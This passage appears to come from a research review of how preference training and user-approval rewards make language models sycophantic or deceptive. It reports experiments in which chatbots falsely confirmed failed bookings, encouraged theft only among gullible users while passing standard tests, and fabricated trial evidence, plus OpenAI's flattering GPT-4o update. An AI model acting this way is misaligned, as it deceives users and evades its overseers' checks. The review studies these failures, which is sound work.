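The same procedure can produce a model that nearly always confirms the mistake or one that nearly always corrects it, depending on whether raters prefer the confirming answer more or less than half the time.

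A β of 10 is at the low end of the typical range. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically multiply the penalty for drift by 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to a β of 10 to 100 here. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the starting model gives equally often, the ideal solution at β = 10 gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. However, the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

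### Why the change is a covariance

A real model can give many answers to a prompt, and their rewards can differ. Shapira and colleagues therefore consider any property of an answer and ask how training changes its frequency. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and let w = e^(βr) be the weight that training gives the answer. Write E for an average over the starting model's answers.

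The new frequency of agreement is the weighted average of g, or E(g × w) / E(w). Subtracting the old frequency, E(g), gives the change:

change = [E(g × w) − E(g) × E(w)] / E(w) = Cov(g, w) / E(w)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since E(w) is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights. The same result holds if g marks answers that contain a false claim or an emoji.

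For a yes-or-no property such as agreement, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the others. Then

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀]

In the example at β = 1, p is 0.3 and m₁ is 1.5 times m₀. Agreement therefore rises by 0.21 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, from 30% to 39%.

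Under very weak optimisation pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so comparing average weights amounts to comparing average rewards. The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If it is positive, a small amount of optimisation increases sycophancy.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

A reward gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them can arise only from mixed comparisons, in which the rater chooses between one of each. A choice between two agreeing answers doesn't show whether the rater prefers agreement to correction. For each mixed comparison, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that the agreeing answer wins into log-odds, then average the log-odds across comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this average equals the reward gap.

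Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose 90% of a model's agreeing answers are plain, and 60% of raters prefer them to a correction. The other 10% are so grovelling that only 1% of raters prefer them. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons with a correction. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the plain answers and −4.60 for the grovelling ones, so their weighted average is about −0.09 and the reward gap favours correction.

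If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, training at β = 1 still raises agreement to 37%, because it largely discards the grovelling answers and keeps the plain ones. The sign of the reward gap only indicates what very weak optimisation will do, so a developer who relied on it here would wrongly expect agreement to fall at any ordinary optimisation pressure.

Raters may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than those of independent raters. If they are right, a user's thumbs-up is riskier than a paid rater's choice. None of the work discussed here tests the conjecture directly, but it fits the earlier evidence that people rate support for their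 own conduct highly.

### Rare answers with very high scores

As β grows, the exponential weights depend more on the highest-scoring answers in each group, so a few such answers can outweigh a difference in average reward. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while correcting answers usually have a reward of 0 but occasionally a much higher one.

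Suppose 5% of corrections are unusually clear and tactful and earn a reward of 3. The average correction still earns only 0.15, far below 1. The table shows the resulting rate of agreement for a model that starts at 30%. It also shows the opposite case, in which all corrections earn 1 and 5% of the agreeing answers earn 3.

| β | Agreement when a few corrections score very highly | Agreement when a few agreeing answers score very highly |
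|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 24% |
| 2 | 13% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 98% |

The last column is more worrying. A developer who tested the model after light training would find that sycophancy had fallen, and might reasonably train harder. The model would then learn the rare style of agreement that raters rate very highly. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were skewed to different degrees on different prompts, so averages alone can be a poor guide to the effects of strong optimisation in practice.

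### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N produces a similar result by a different route. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. If there are no ties, a given answer wins when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies an answer's original probability by

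N × U^(N−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same weight. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while the likelihood of one at the median falls almost to zero. These weights average 1, so the change in agreement is their covariance with g. Unlike the result for training, this result does not assume an idealised optimiser, because it describes the sampling procedure exactly.

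Best-of-4 selection depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction, selection raises agreement from 30% to 76%. If every correction scores higher, agreement falls to 0.8%. In training, by contrast, the size of the gap between scores determines how quickly the odds of agreement change.

Rare high scores can reverse the trend here too. When 5% of corrections earn a reward of 3, agreement rises from 30% to 71% at N = 8, then falls to 10% at N = 64, because a pool that large usually contains one of those corrections.

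### How often agreement scored higher

To find out how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, as in the muscle example. In others the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 putting accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models that other researchers had trained on human comparisons. The answers supporting the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenge and similar across three reward models, the largest with more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

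These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, broadly in line with the raters discussed earlier, who usually chose the more accurate answer when they could compare two. But the prompts were designed to contain pressure, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday conversations.

The researchers next ran best-of-N with a separate language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive reward gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. This is the most direct support for the theory, because the same selection method shifted the same model's sycophancy in both of the directions the theory predicted.

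They also compared an open model before and after reinforcement learning on preferences, and found it was more sycophantic afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because they took both versions from an existing project instead of training a model on the rewards they had measured.

Style may account for part of the gaps. The instructions for the agreeing answers forbade admitting that the user might be wrong, so those answers probably sounded more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts were also poor tests of false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves no mistake to correct.

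### The starting model

In the two-group formula, the factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. A model that starts at 1% therefore has little agreement to amplify. If 60% of raters prefer agreement, it reaches 1.5% at β = 1 and 5% at β = 4, while the model that starts at 30% reaches 39% and 68%.

This protection fails under stronger pressure. Li and Liu (2026) show in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a rare answer overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, multiplied by the pressure, makes up for its lower starting probability. With an advantage of 0.41 points, agreement becomes the more likely answer at a pressure of about β = 2 for the model that starts at 30%, β = 11 for one that starts at 1%, and β = 17 for one that starts at 0.1%.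 The share of agreement rises slowly at first and then quickly around the crossing point, so the shift can look sudden.

The same inertia preserves mistakes the starting model already makes. If a model agrees with a false belief 99% of the time and only 40% of raters approve of that agreement, training at β = 1 lowers agreement only to 98.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) derives this effect. If the starting probability is 100%, training doesn't lower agreement at all. Good ratings may fail to remove an entrenched mistake unless developers optimise strongly enough for them.

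Much of a chatbot's sycophancy seems to be present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their development, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning to follow instructions but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five.

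One would expect these mixed results if the reward gap is positive in some cases and negative in others. They also suggest that real changes can be much smaller than the example's jump from 30% to 96%. But stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the text used for instruction training, so human ratings may have had some influence during instruction training too.

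A model that knows the right answer can still start with a high rate of agreement. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of open models. Even those with no training as chatbots shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt. The tendency to give up an answer after the user objected came largely from later training. When the user named an alternative, most of the models with this later training gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. A developer therefore can't infer p, the formula's rate of agreement under the user's pressure, from how well the model answers neutral questions.

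### Ranking a pool and retraining a model

The covariance formula works for any non-negative weights, so it also describes a feed. Let g be 1 for a false post and 0 for any other, and let w be the attention a post gets from its position. False posts' share of attention minus their share of the candidate pool is Cov(g, w) / E(w). Compared with showing the pool at random, ranking amplifies falsehood if false posts tend to get better positions and reduces it if they tend to get worse ones.

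Suppose a reader sees ten posts, three of them false, and the chance of a click falls with position by the amount D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated in their news experiment. If the posts are otherwise equally appealing, the false ones get 39% of clicks when placed at the top and 22% when placed at the bottom. Choosing which posts appear can matter far more than ordering them. If 450 of 1,500 candidate posts (30%) are false, an algorithm that scored ten of the false ones highest could fill the whole screen with them.

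Ranking and best-of-N can only return items already in their pool. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was. With N = 16, an answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries appears at most 1.6% of the time, however highly it scores. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N on the KL divergence from the starting model, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and only 3.6 for N = 100.

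Training on the selected answers removes that limit, because the next round draws from a changed model. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers initially agree with the user, and these always score highest. The developer draws 16 answers to each prompt, trains the model to reproduce the highest-scoring one, and repeats the process. If the model learns the winning answers perfectly, agreement rises to 1.6% after one round, 23% after two and 98% after three. A feed's algorithm can't change its own pool of posts this way, although people may write more of whatever it promotes.

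Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that changes to a model's parameters can also carry a once unlikely behaviour over to other prompts. The behaviour is rarely new in a strict mathematical sense, because a language model normally gives every possible sequence of words at least a tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore ask which answers a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts, which in practice rules out an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

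The reward affects how far training can extend that practical range. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that models learn an answer more easily if they already produce it fairly often, since training can reward only answers the model produces. But if the reward is correct and gives enough guidance along the way, reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the starting model had almost no chance of producing. A reward model that consistently scores flattery higher might guide a model step by step toward forms of flattery it would not have produced before, though the experiment did not test that.

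Theoretical work on repeated training also predicts that models converge on what people select. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), the average reward rises with each round of training on selected outputs, while the variation in reward disappears. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets people's tastes change in response to what the model shows them. Without outside data, an option that starts with an advantage eventually takes over. If developers mix in enough outside reference data, the system settles at the same outcome wherever it starts, but that outcome is accurate only if the reference data is accurate.

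### What the theorem assumes away

Shapira and colleagues assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and an optimiser that reaches the ideal solution. Real reward models have errors of their own, so reward hacking could make a model more sycophantic even where raters preferred the truth.

The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that raters' preferences fit a single scale, which may be false. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which it is false. The raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model scores correction higher by 0.07. Shapira and colleagues show that the model is certain to lean the same way as the raters only when the raters' lean is large compared with the model's error in fitting it.

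The analysis also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them and can carry a habit from one kind of conversation to another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in OLMo 3, an open model. The rate at which it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

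The rise has no obvious cause in the training data. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Going by those pairs alone, training should have reduced sycophancy. Almost no examples involved a user objecting to an answer, either.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that had written the answers. In half of the data, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in under pressure. Training on those pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

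The swap is a real example of one procedure either increasing or decreasing sycophancy. But no human had chosen between those answers, and the model apparently learned sycophancy from pairs that rarely showed it. Checking whether raters reward agreement on each prompt, as the theorem suggests, would have missed the cause.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the raters and the reward model stay fixed, so it does not cover the slower feedback loop between one version of a chatbot and the next. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. A later section compares this penalty with repairs for feeds.

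## Experiments that trained models on audience approval

To test the pessimists' prediction, researchers have trained small models to please or persuade an audience and counted false claims before and after. The audience could not check the claims, and false ones usually became more common. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from one model trained with one method. Another model in the same experiment produced less disinformation after training.

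Language models simulated the audience in almost all of these experiments. The results therefore show what a model can learn from a given kind of reaction, but not how often real people react that way.

### Sales pitches, speeches and news posts

El and Zou trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing.

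For each training item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each character chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. Under rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the version that most characters preferred. Under a method that El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters thought of both versions.

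A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the test messages. For speeches and posts, it looked for any number or statistic that was missing from the source, which El and Zou count as disinformation. For sales pitches, it looked for unfair or deceptive trade practices. The table shows the share of messages it flagged:

| Task and model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
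|---|---|---|---|
| News posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| News posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Campaign speeches, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign speeches, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The 188.6% rise is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of news posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Llama's rate fell by 14.7% under rejection fine-tuning and 28.9% under text feedback, even though its trained posts beat the untrained model's slightly more than half the time. Qwen's rate was still lower than Llama's after the rise. Training for likes therefore increased falsehood in only one of the two models in this task, though it did so in both for campaign speeches.

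Chance may account for some of these changes. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The untrained Qwen model's rate on news posts rose from 1.66% to 2.70%, while the untrained Llama model's fell from 7.78% to 5.86%. These models had not learned from either audience, so their rates should have been about the same both times. The differences suggest that the rate can vary by one or two percentage points from one batch of posts to the next. The reported margins of error do not include this variation, because they come from running the GPT-4o check three times.

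With the second audience, text feedback still raised Qwen's rate on news posts, to 4.79%, but rejection fine-tuning lowered it to 2.38%. Llama's rate fell under both methods. In campaign speeches, the average change across models and methods was almost zero. Only misleading sales pitches and populist language, which is rhetoric rather than falsehood, became more common in both models, under both methods and with both audiences.

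The disinformation check is also narrow. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. The check catches that, but it would miss a post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing without adding a number.

Audience approval may not explain all of the increases. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in only 50.1% of contests, and after text feedback in 50.5%. The model had learned almost nothing about pleasing buyers, yet more of its pitches were misleading. Any further training can change a model's behavior, and El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, like the one Dong and colleagues used for climate comments, would have shown how much of the change came from selection.

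El and Zou checked one result with real people. In 925 choices between pairs of product descriptions, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's description 56.2% of the time, close to its 55.9% success rate with the simulated buyers. This is good evidence that the sales appeal carried over to humans. But El and Zou asked only which description would make people more likely to buy, so the result does not show that people liked the false claims. They ran no such test for speeches or news posts, the two tasks where they measured disinformation.

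### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

The experiment by Williams and colleagues was closer to how a chatbot company might use feedback. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels, ran new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

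One of the four settings produced plain falsehoods. Simulated users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would give a good rating long before discovering at the airport that there was no booking.

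The other settings mostly produced sycophancy or harmful advice:

- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their views, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.
- Users described a temptation such as gambling, violence or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medicine from work, the chatbot described the theft as a temporary loan.
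- Users were unsure whether to try something risky, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. This can mislead someone without a single false sentence.

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost every case. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues also found it in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

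These results show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how common it would be. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience afterwards, which could raise their ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both setups are unrealistic.

### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Most users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the temptation setting in which only some users did. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user. The profiles suggested that the users who rewarded encouragement were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

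Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The majority's ratings did not protect the minority because the prompt included each user's profile, so the chatbot could get higher ratings by treating the two groups differently.

The chatbot also learned to tell users apart when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In later tests, half of the users rewarded encouragement. When the profiles differed only in that these users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to distinguish them faster than it had from signs of gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful. In another test, the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the chatbot had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully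 in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded encouragement and in 20% of those with users who did not.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed examples from publicly available safety datasets into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the temptation setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who looked only at those scores might conclude that the remedy had worked.

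The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. The filter often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely confirming bookings and started talking users out of them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this as a problem, although its instructions said that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. In the temptation and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after learning only from borderline ones. Training on a dataset with no obviously bad examples can therefore still produce bad behaviour.

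### Hurried human evaluators

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, but they cite an experiment with human evaluators, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. The evaluators had limited time to judge answers to factual and programming questions. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators that wrong answers were right.

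Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making them more frequent. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers in 100 both before and after training, but evaluators accept 16 of them before and 24 after. Its users then believe more of its errors, and the next reward model learns from less accurate ratings. Measuring only the model's accuracy would not reveal either problem.

The models in that experiment are now old, and not every paid rater is as hurried as its evaluators were. The experiment is still evidence that the problem doesn't depend on a language model playing the human. Williams and colleagues point out that paid evaluators have one advantage over users. A model usually has no information about the individual evaluator, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

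### Winning over a juror

Approval and persuasion are different goals, since an argument can change people's minds without pleasing them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) reports the effects of training that rewards persuasion alone. The researchers used 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Small Qwen models acted as prosecutors, and a larger one acted as the juror.

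The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for using the required format. A "neutral" juror started at 50% and a "stubborn" one at 10%.

On average, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's belief from 0.10 to 0.59 before training, and from 0.10 to 0.96 after 100 training steps. The number of fabricated claims grew from about one per case to more than six. In one theft case heard before the First World War, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub. After training, almost every argument to the stubborn juror contained fabricated evidence, compared with 73% of those to the neutral juror.

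The rules of the game made fabrication unusually effective. The juror could not see the list of evidence and was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A human juror would hear from the defence and probably question the video. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but training on the reward overrode that instruction.

Without further training, the same models also fabricated more claims outside the courtroom, when they played a seller trying to arrange a house viewing or a nutritionist advising a patient.

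### Deception or hallucination?

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutor could tell that its claims were false. They call a false claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence does not support it, and hallucination if the model mistakes it for real evidence. To distinguish the two, they showed the model claims it had fabricated and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked once as a plain question alongside the evidence, and once during the trial, while the model was still acting as prosecutor.

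Training apparently made the models fabricate more and also made them worse at noticing fabrications. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false than earlier ones, which suggests that the fabrications had become bolder. But when the researchers showed the same claims to models from different stages of training, the later models accepted more of them as true.

Models accepted more false claims during the trial than when asked the plain question. Wei and colleagues interpret this as more hallucination under pressure. It could also be more deception, because a prosecutor who has just invented a witness has a reason to tell the judge that the witness is real. The plain question is the better test, though a model answering it might recognise an error it had missed while writing.

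Wei and colleagues taught a model to spot false claims while training it to persuade. It became almost perfect at identifying fabrications when asked, but used nearly as many forbidden tactics as before, including fabrication and pressure on the juror. This suggests that hallucination was not the main cause, and that teaching a model to recognise falsehoods does little to stop it using them if the reward still favours them.

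### What reduced the fabrication

Instructions alone had little lasting effect. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor a list of 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Before persuasion training began, the list cut the use of forbidden tactics by 6.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Examples of honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini reduced it further, by 45.1% and 16.4%. Most of the benefit disappeared as training continued, because the reward had not changed.

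Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic the prosecutor used in a case. Suppose an honest argument moves the juror from 0.10 to 0.60, while fabricated evidence moves the juror to 0.96, with or without added pressure to convict:

| Argument | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fabricated evidence | 0.86 | 0.56 |
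| Fabricated evidence and pressure | 0.86 | 0.26 |

In this example, the penalty removes the advantage of combining the two tactics, but fabrication by itself still beats honesty. The penalty also applies only once to each kind of tactic, so six fabricated claims incur the same penalty as one. This may partly explain why the penalty in the experiment reduced pressure and other coercive tactics more than it reduced false or distorted claims.

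After 200 training steps with the penalty and the list of tactics, the models used about 56% fewer forbidden tactics. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples brought the reduction to 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger. The prosecutors still became more persuasive during training, but much less so than without the penalty.

So a developer can reduce fabrication while still rewarding persuasion, as the conditional view predicts, but the model becomes less persuasive. The penalty also depends on a judge that can compare each claim with a complete list of evidence, and no such list exists for most questions people ask a chatbot.

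### Learning from customers' thanks

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested, over much longer periods, whether repeated feedback would correct a chatbot's early mistakes. It used very small Qwen models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, the longest covering a year.

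In the first group of experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store for a user who knew whether each purchase was right. When the model's attempts were judged by the true outcome, its average score on unseen tasks reached 63 out of 100 by day 14, compared with 14 for a model that never trained. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Five models that used the user's comments to help judge their own attempts also declined, from a peak average of 52 in the first week to 5 at the end of the year.

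Kongsilp then used a separate model to classify each attempt as a success or failure from the user's reaction. It often misclassified failures when the user was polite. For example, it could count an attempt as a success when a shopper gave up but left with warm thanks for the effort. Three of five models collapsed after learning from one to three of these mislabeled failures on their first night.

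An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of the five models that learned from it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but between 9 and 22 on day 60, though nearly all of the attempts they had learned from were real successes. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp could not establish whether that caused the decline.

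Reading reactions more accurately helped even less in a customer-service simulation, where customers could not see the company's database and often sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had not made. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it even though it had failed to do so. The separate model correctly recognised that the customer was satisfied, so the models learned from the failed conversation. In all, 80% of the conversations the models learned from were failures.

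The 1.7-billion-parameter models that learned from customers' reactions completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Customers' mistakes don't explain the whole decline, because models that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%. With three models in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practised. At the end, models that learned from true successes completed 35% of these tasks, while those that learned from customers' reactions completed 2%.

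Kongsilp measured whether the agent completed tasks, but did not record how often it misled customers, for example by falsely telling them that the flights were cancelled. In the online store, collapse mostly meant that the model stopped buying anything. Training on mistaken approval can therefore make a model useless without making it better at deceiving people.

### What a simulated audience can show

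In all four experiments with simulated audiences, the people giving the reward lacked information they would have needed to catch a falsehood or a failure:

| Experiment | What earned the reward | What the audience could not see |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | The preference of most of 20 characters | The product description, biography or article |
| Williams and colleagues, booking setting | A high rating from the user | The booking error |
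| Wei and colleagues | A rise in the juror's belief in guilt | The full list of evidence |
| Kongsilp, customer service | Apparent satisfaction at the end of the conversation | The company's database |

An audience like this cannot reward accuracy itself, so an accurate post can win only by sounding better. These experiments therefore leave out much of what favors accurate answers in ordinary ratings. In Findeis and colleagues' study, for example, non-experts usually chose the more accurate answer. El and Zou suggest that real users might draw on what they know to punish fabrication.

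That makes the experiments a poor guide to the average effect of training on ratings, but a better guide to its effect on questions whose answers users can't check, such as whether a mole is harmless or whether an agent has sent a payment. For such questions, a real user may be in much the same position as the simulated juror, and the risk should grow as people ask chatbots to do more tasks that they can't observe.

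El and Zou warn that a model simulating an audience may favour text in its own style. In the persuasion experiment, the same Qwen model played the juror and counted the forbidden tactics, so an error in its judgement could have affected both. Wei and colleagues had people review its verdicts on 30 conversations, and the reviewers agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The remedies also showed similar trends with a DeepSeek model as the juror.

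### Viral rumours or falsehoods fitted to the listener

El and Zou's news posts come closest to the false stories that spread through feeds, because each post had to appeal to most of a varied audience. But the characters voted separately and could not share anything, so the experiment did not measure how far a false post would spread. The reported errors are also unlike the surprising rumours that Vosoughi and colleagues traced on Twitter. An error such as reporting 80 deaths instead of 78 would give few people a reason to share a news story.

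The other falsehoods depended on the listener or the task. The prosecutor made up evidence for a particular case, and made up more when the juror was harder to convince. The booking chatbot falsely told users it had done what they had just asked. In the temptation setting, the chatbot gave one person advice it would not have given another. None of these statements would interest many other people, and most would make no sense outside the conversation.

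Personal falsehoods of this kind spread less than a viral rumour, but they are harder to find. Researchers can look for viral falsehoods among a platform's most shared posts, while private conversations have no such list. If a chatbot misleads only the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, a researcher who reads one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of seeing none of those it misleads. Standard test questions may reveal even less, because they contain no sign of who is asking. When Williams and colleagues gave such tests to the chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users, it scored no worse on sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

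## What happened when widely used chatbots were trained on user reactions

OpenAI and Meta have both described the effects of using people's reactions to train chatbots that have millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. A Meta chatbot trained to earn heart reactions became more cheerful and began saying goodbye for no reason. Meta's character chatbots became more engaging over most of their fifteen versions, but an early version did worse on knowledge and mathematics tests than the model it was built on.

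Neither company published how often its chatbot made false claims before and after this training. Their accounts are good evidence about flattery and tone, but weak evidence about misinformation.

### OpenAI's flattering update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for its models), and whether users like it. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model.

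The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and feedback, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

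OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the rewards, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the original reward scores correcting the user's mistake 0.5 points above agreeing with it, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 1 point above correction. If the thumbs reward counts for 20% of the total, correction still scores higher by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. If it counts for 40%, agreement scores higher by 0.1 points, and training makes the model more sycophantic.

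Changes that pass when tested separately can also fail when combined. If the correction leads by 0.2 points and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.15, the correction stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly gives some people the new version and others the old one. The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

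OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If a model has learned to win thumbs-ups through flattery, a test that counts thumbs-ups will make it look better. Results from the company's other automated tests also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

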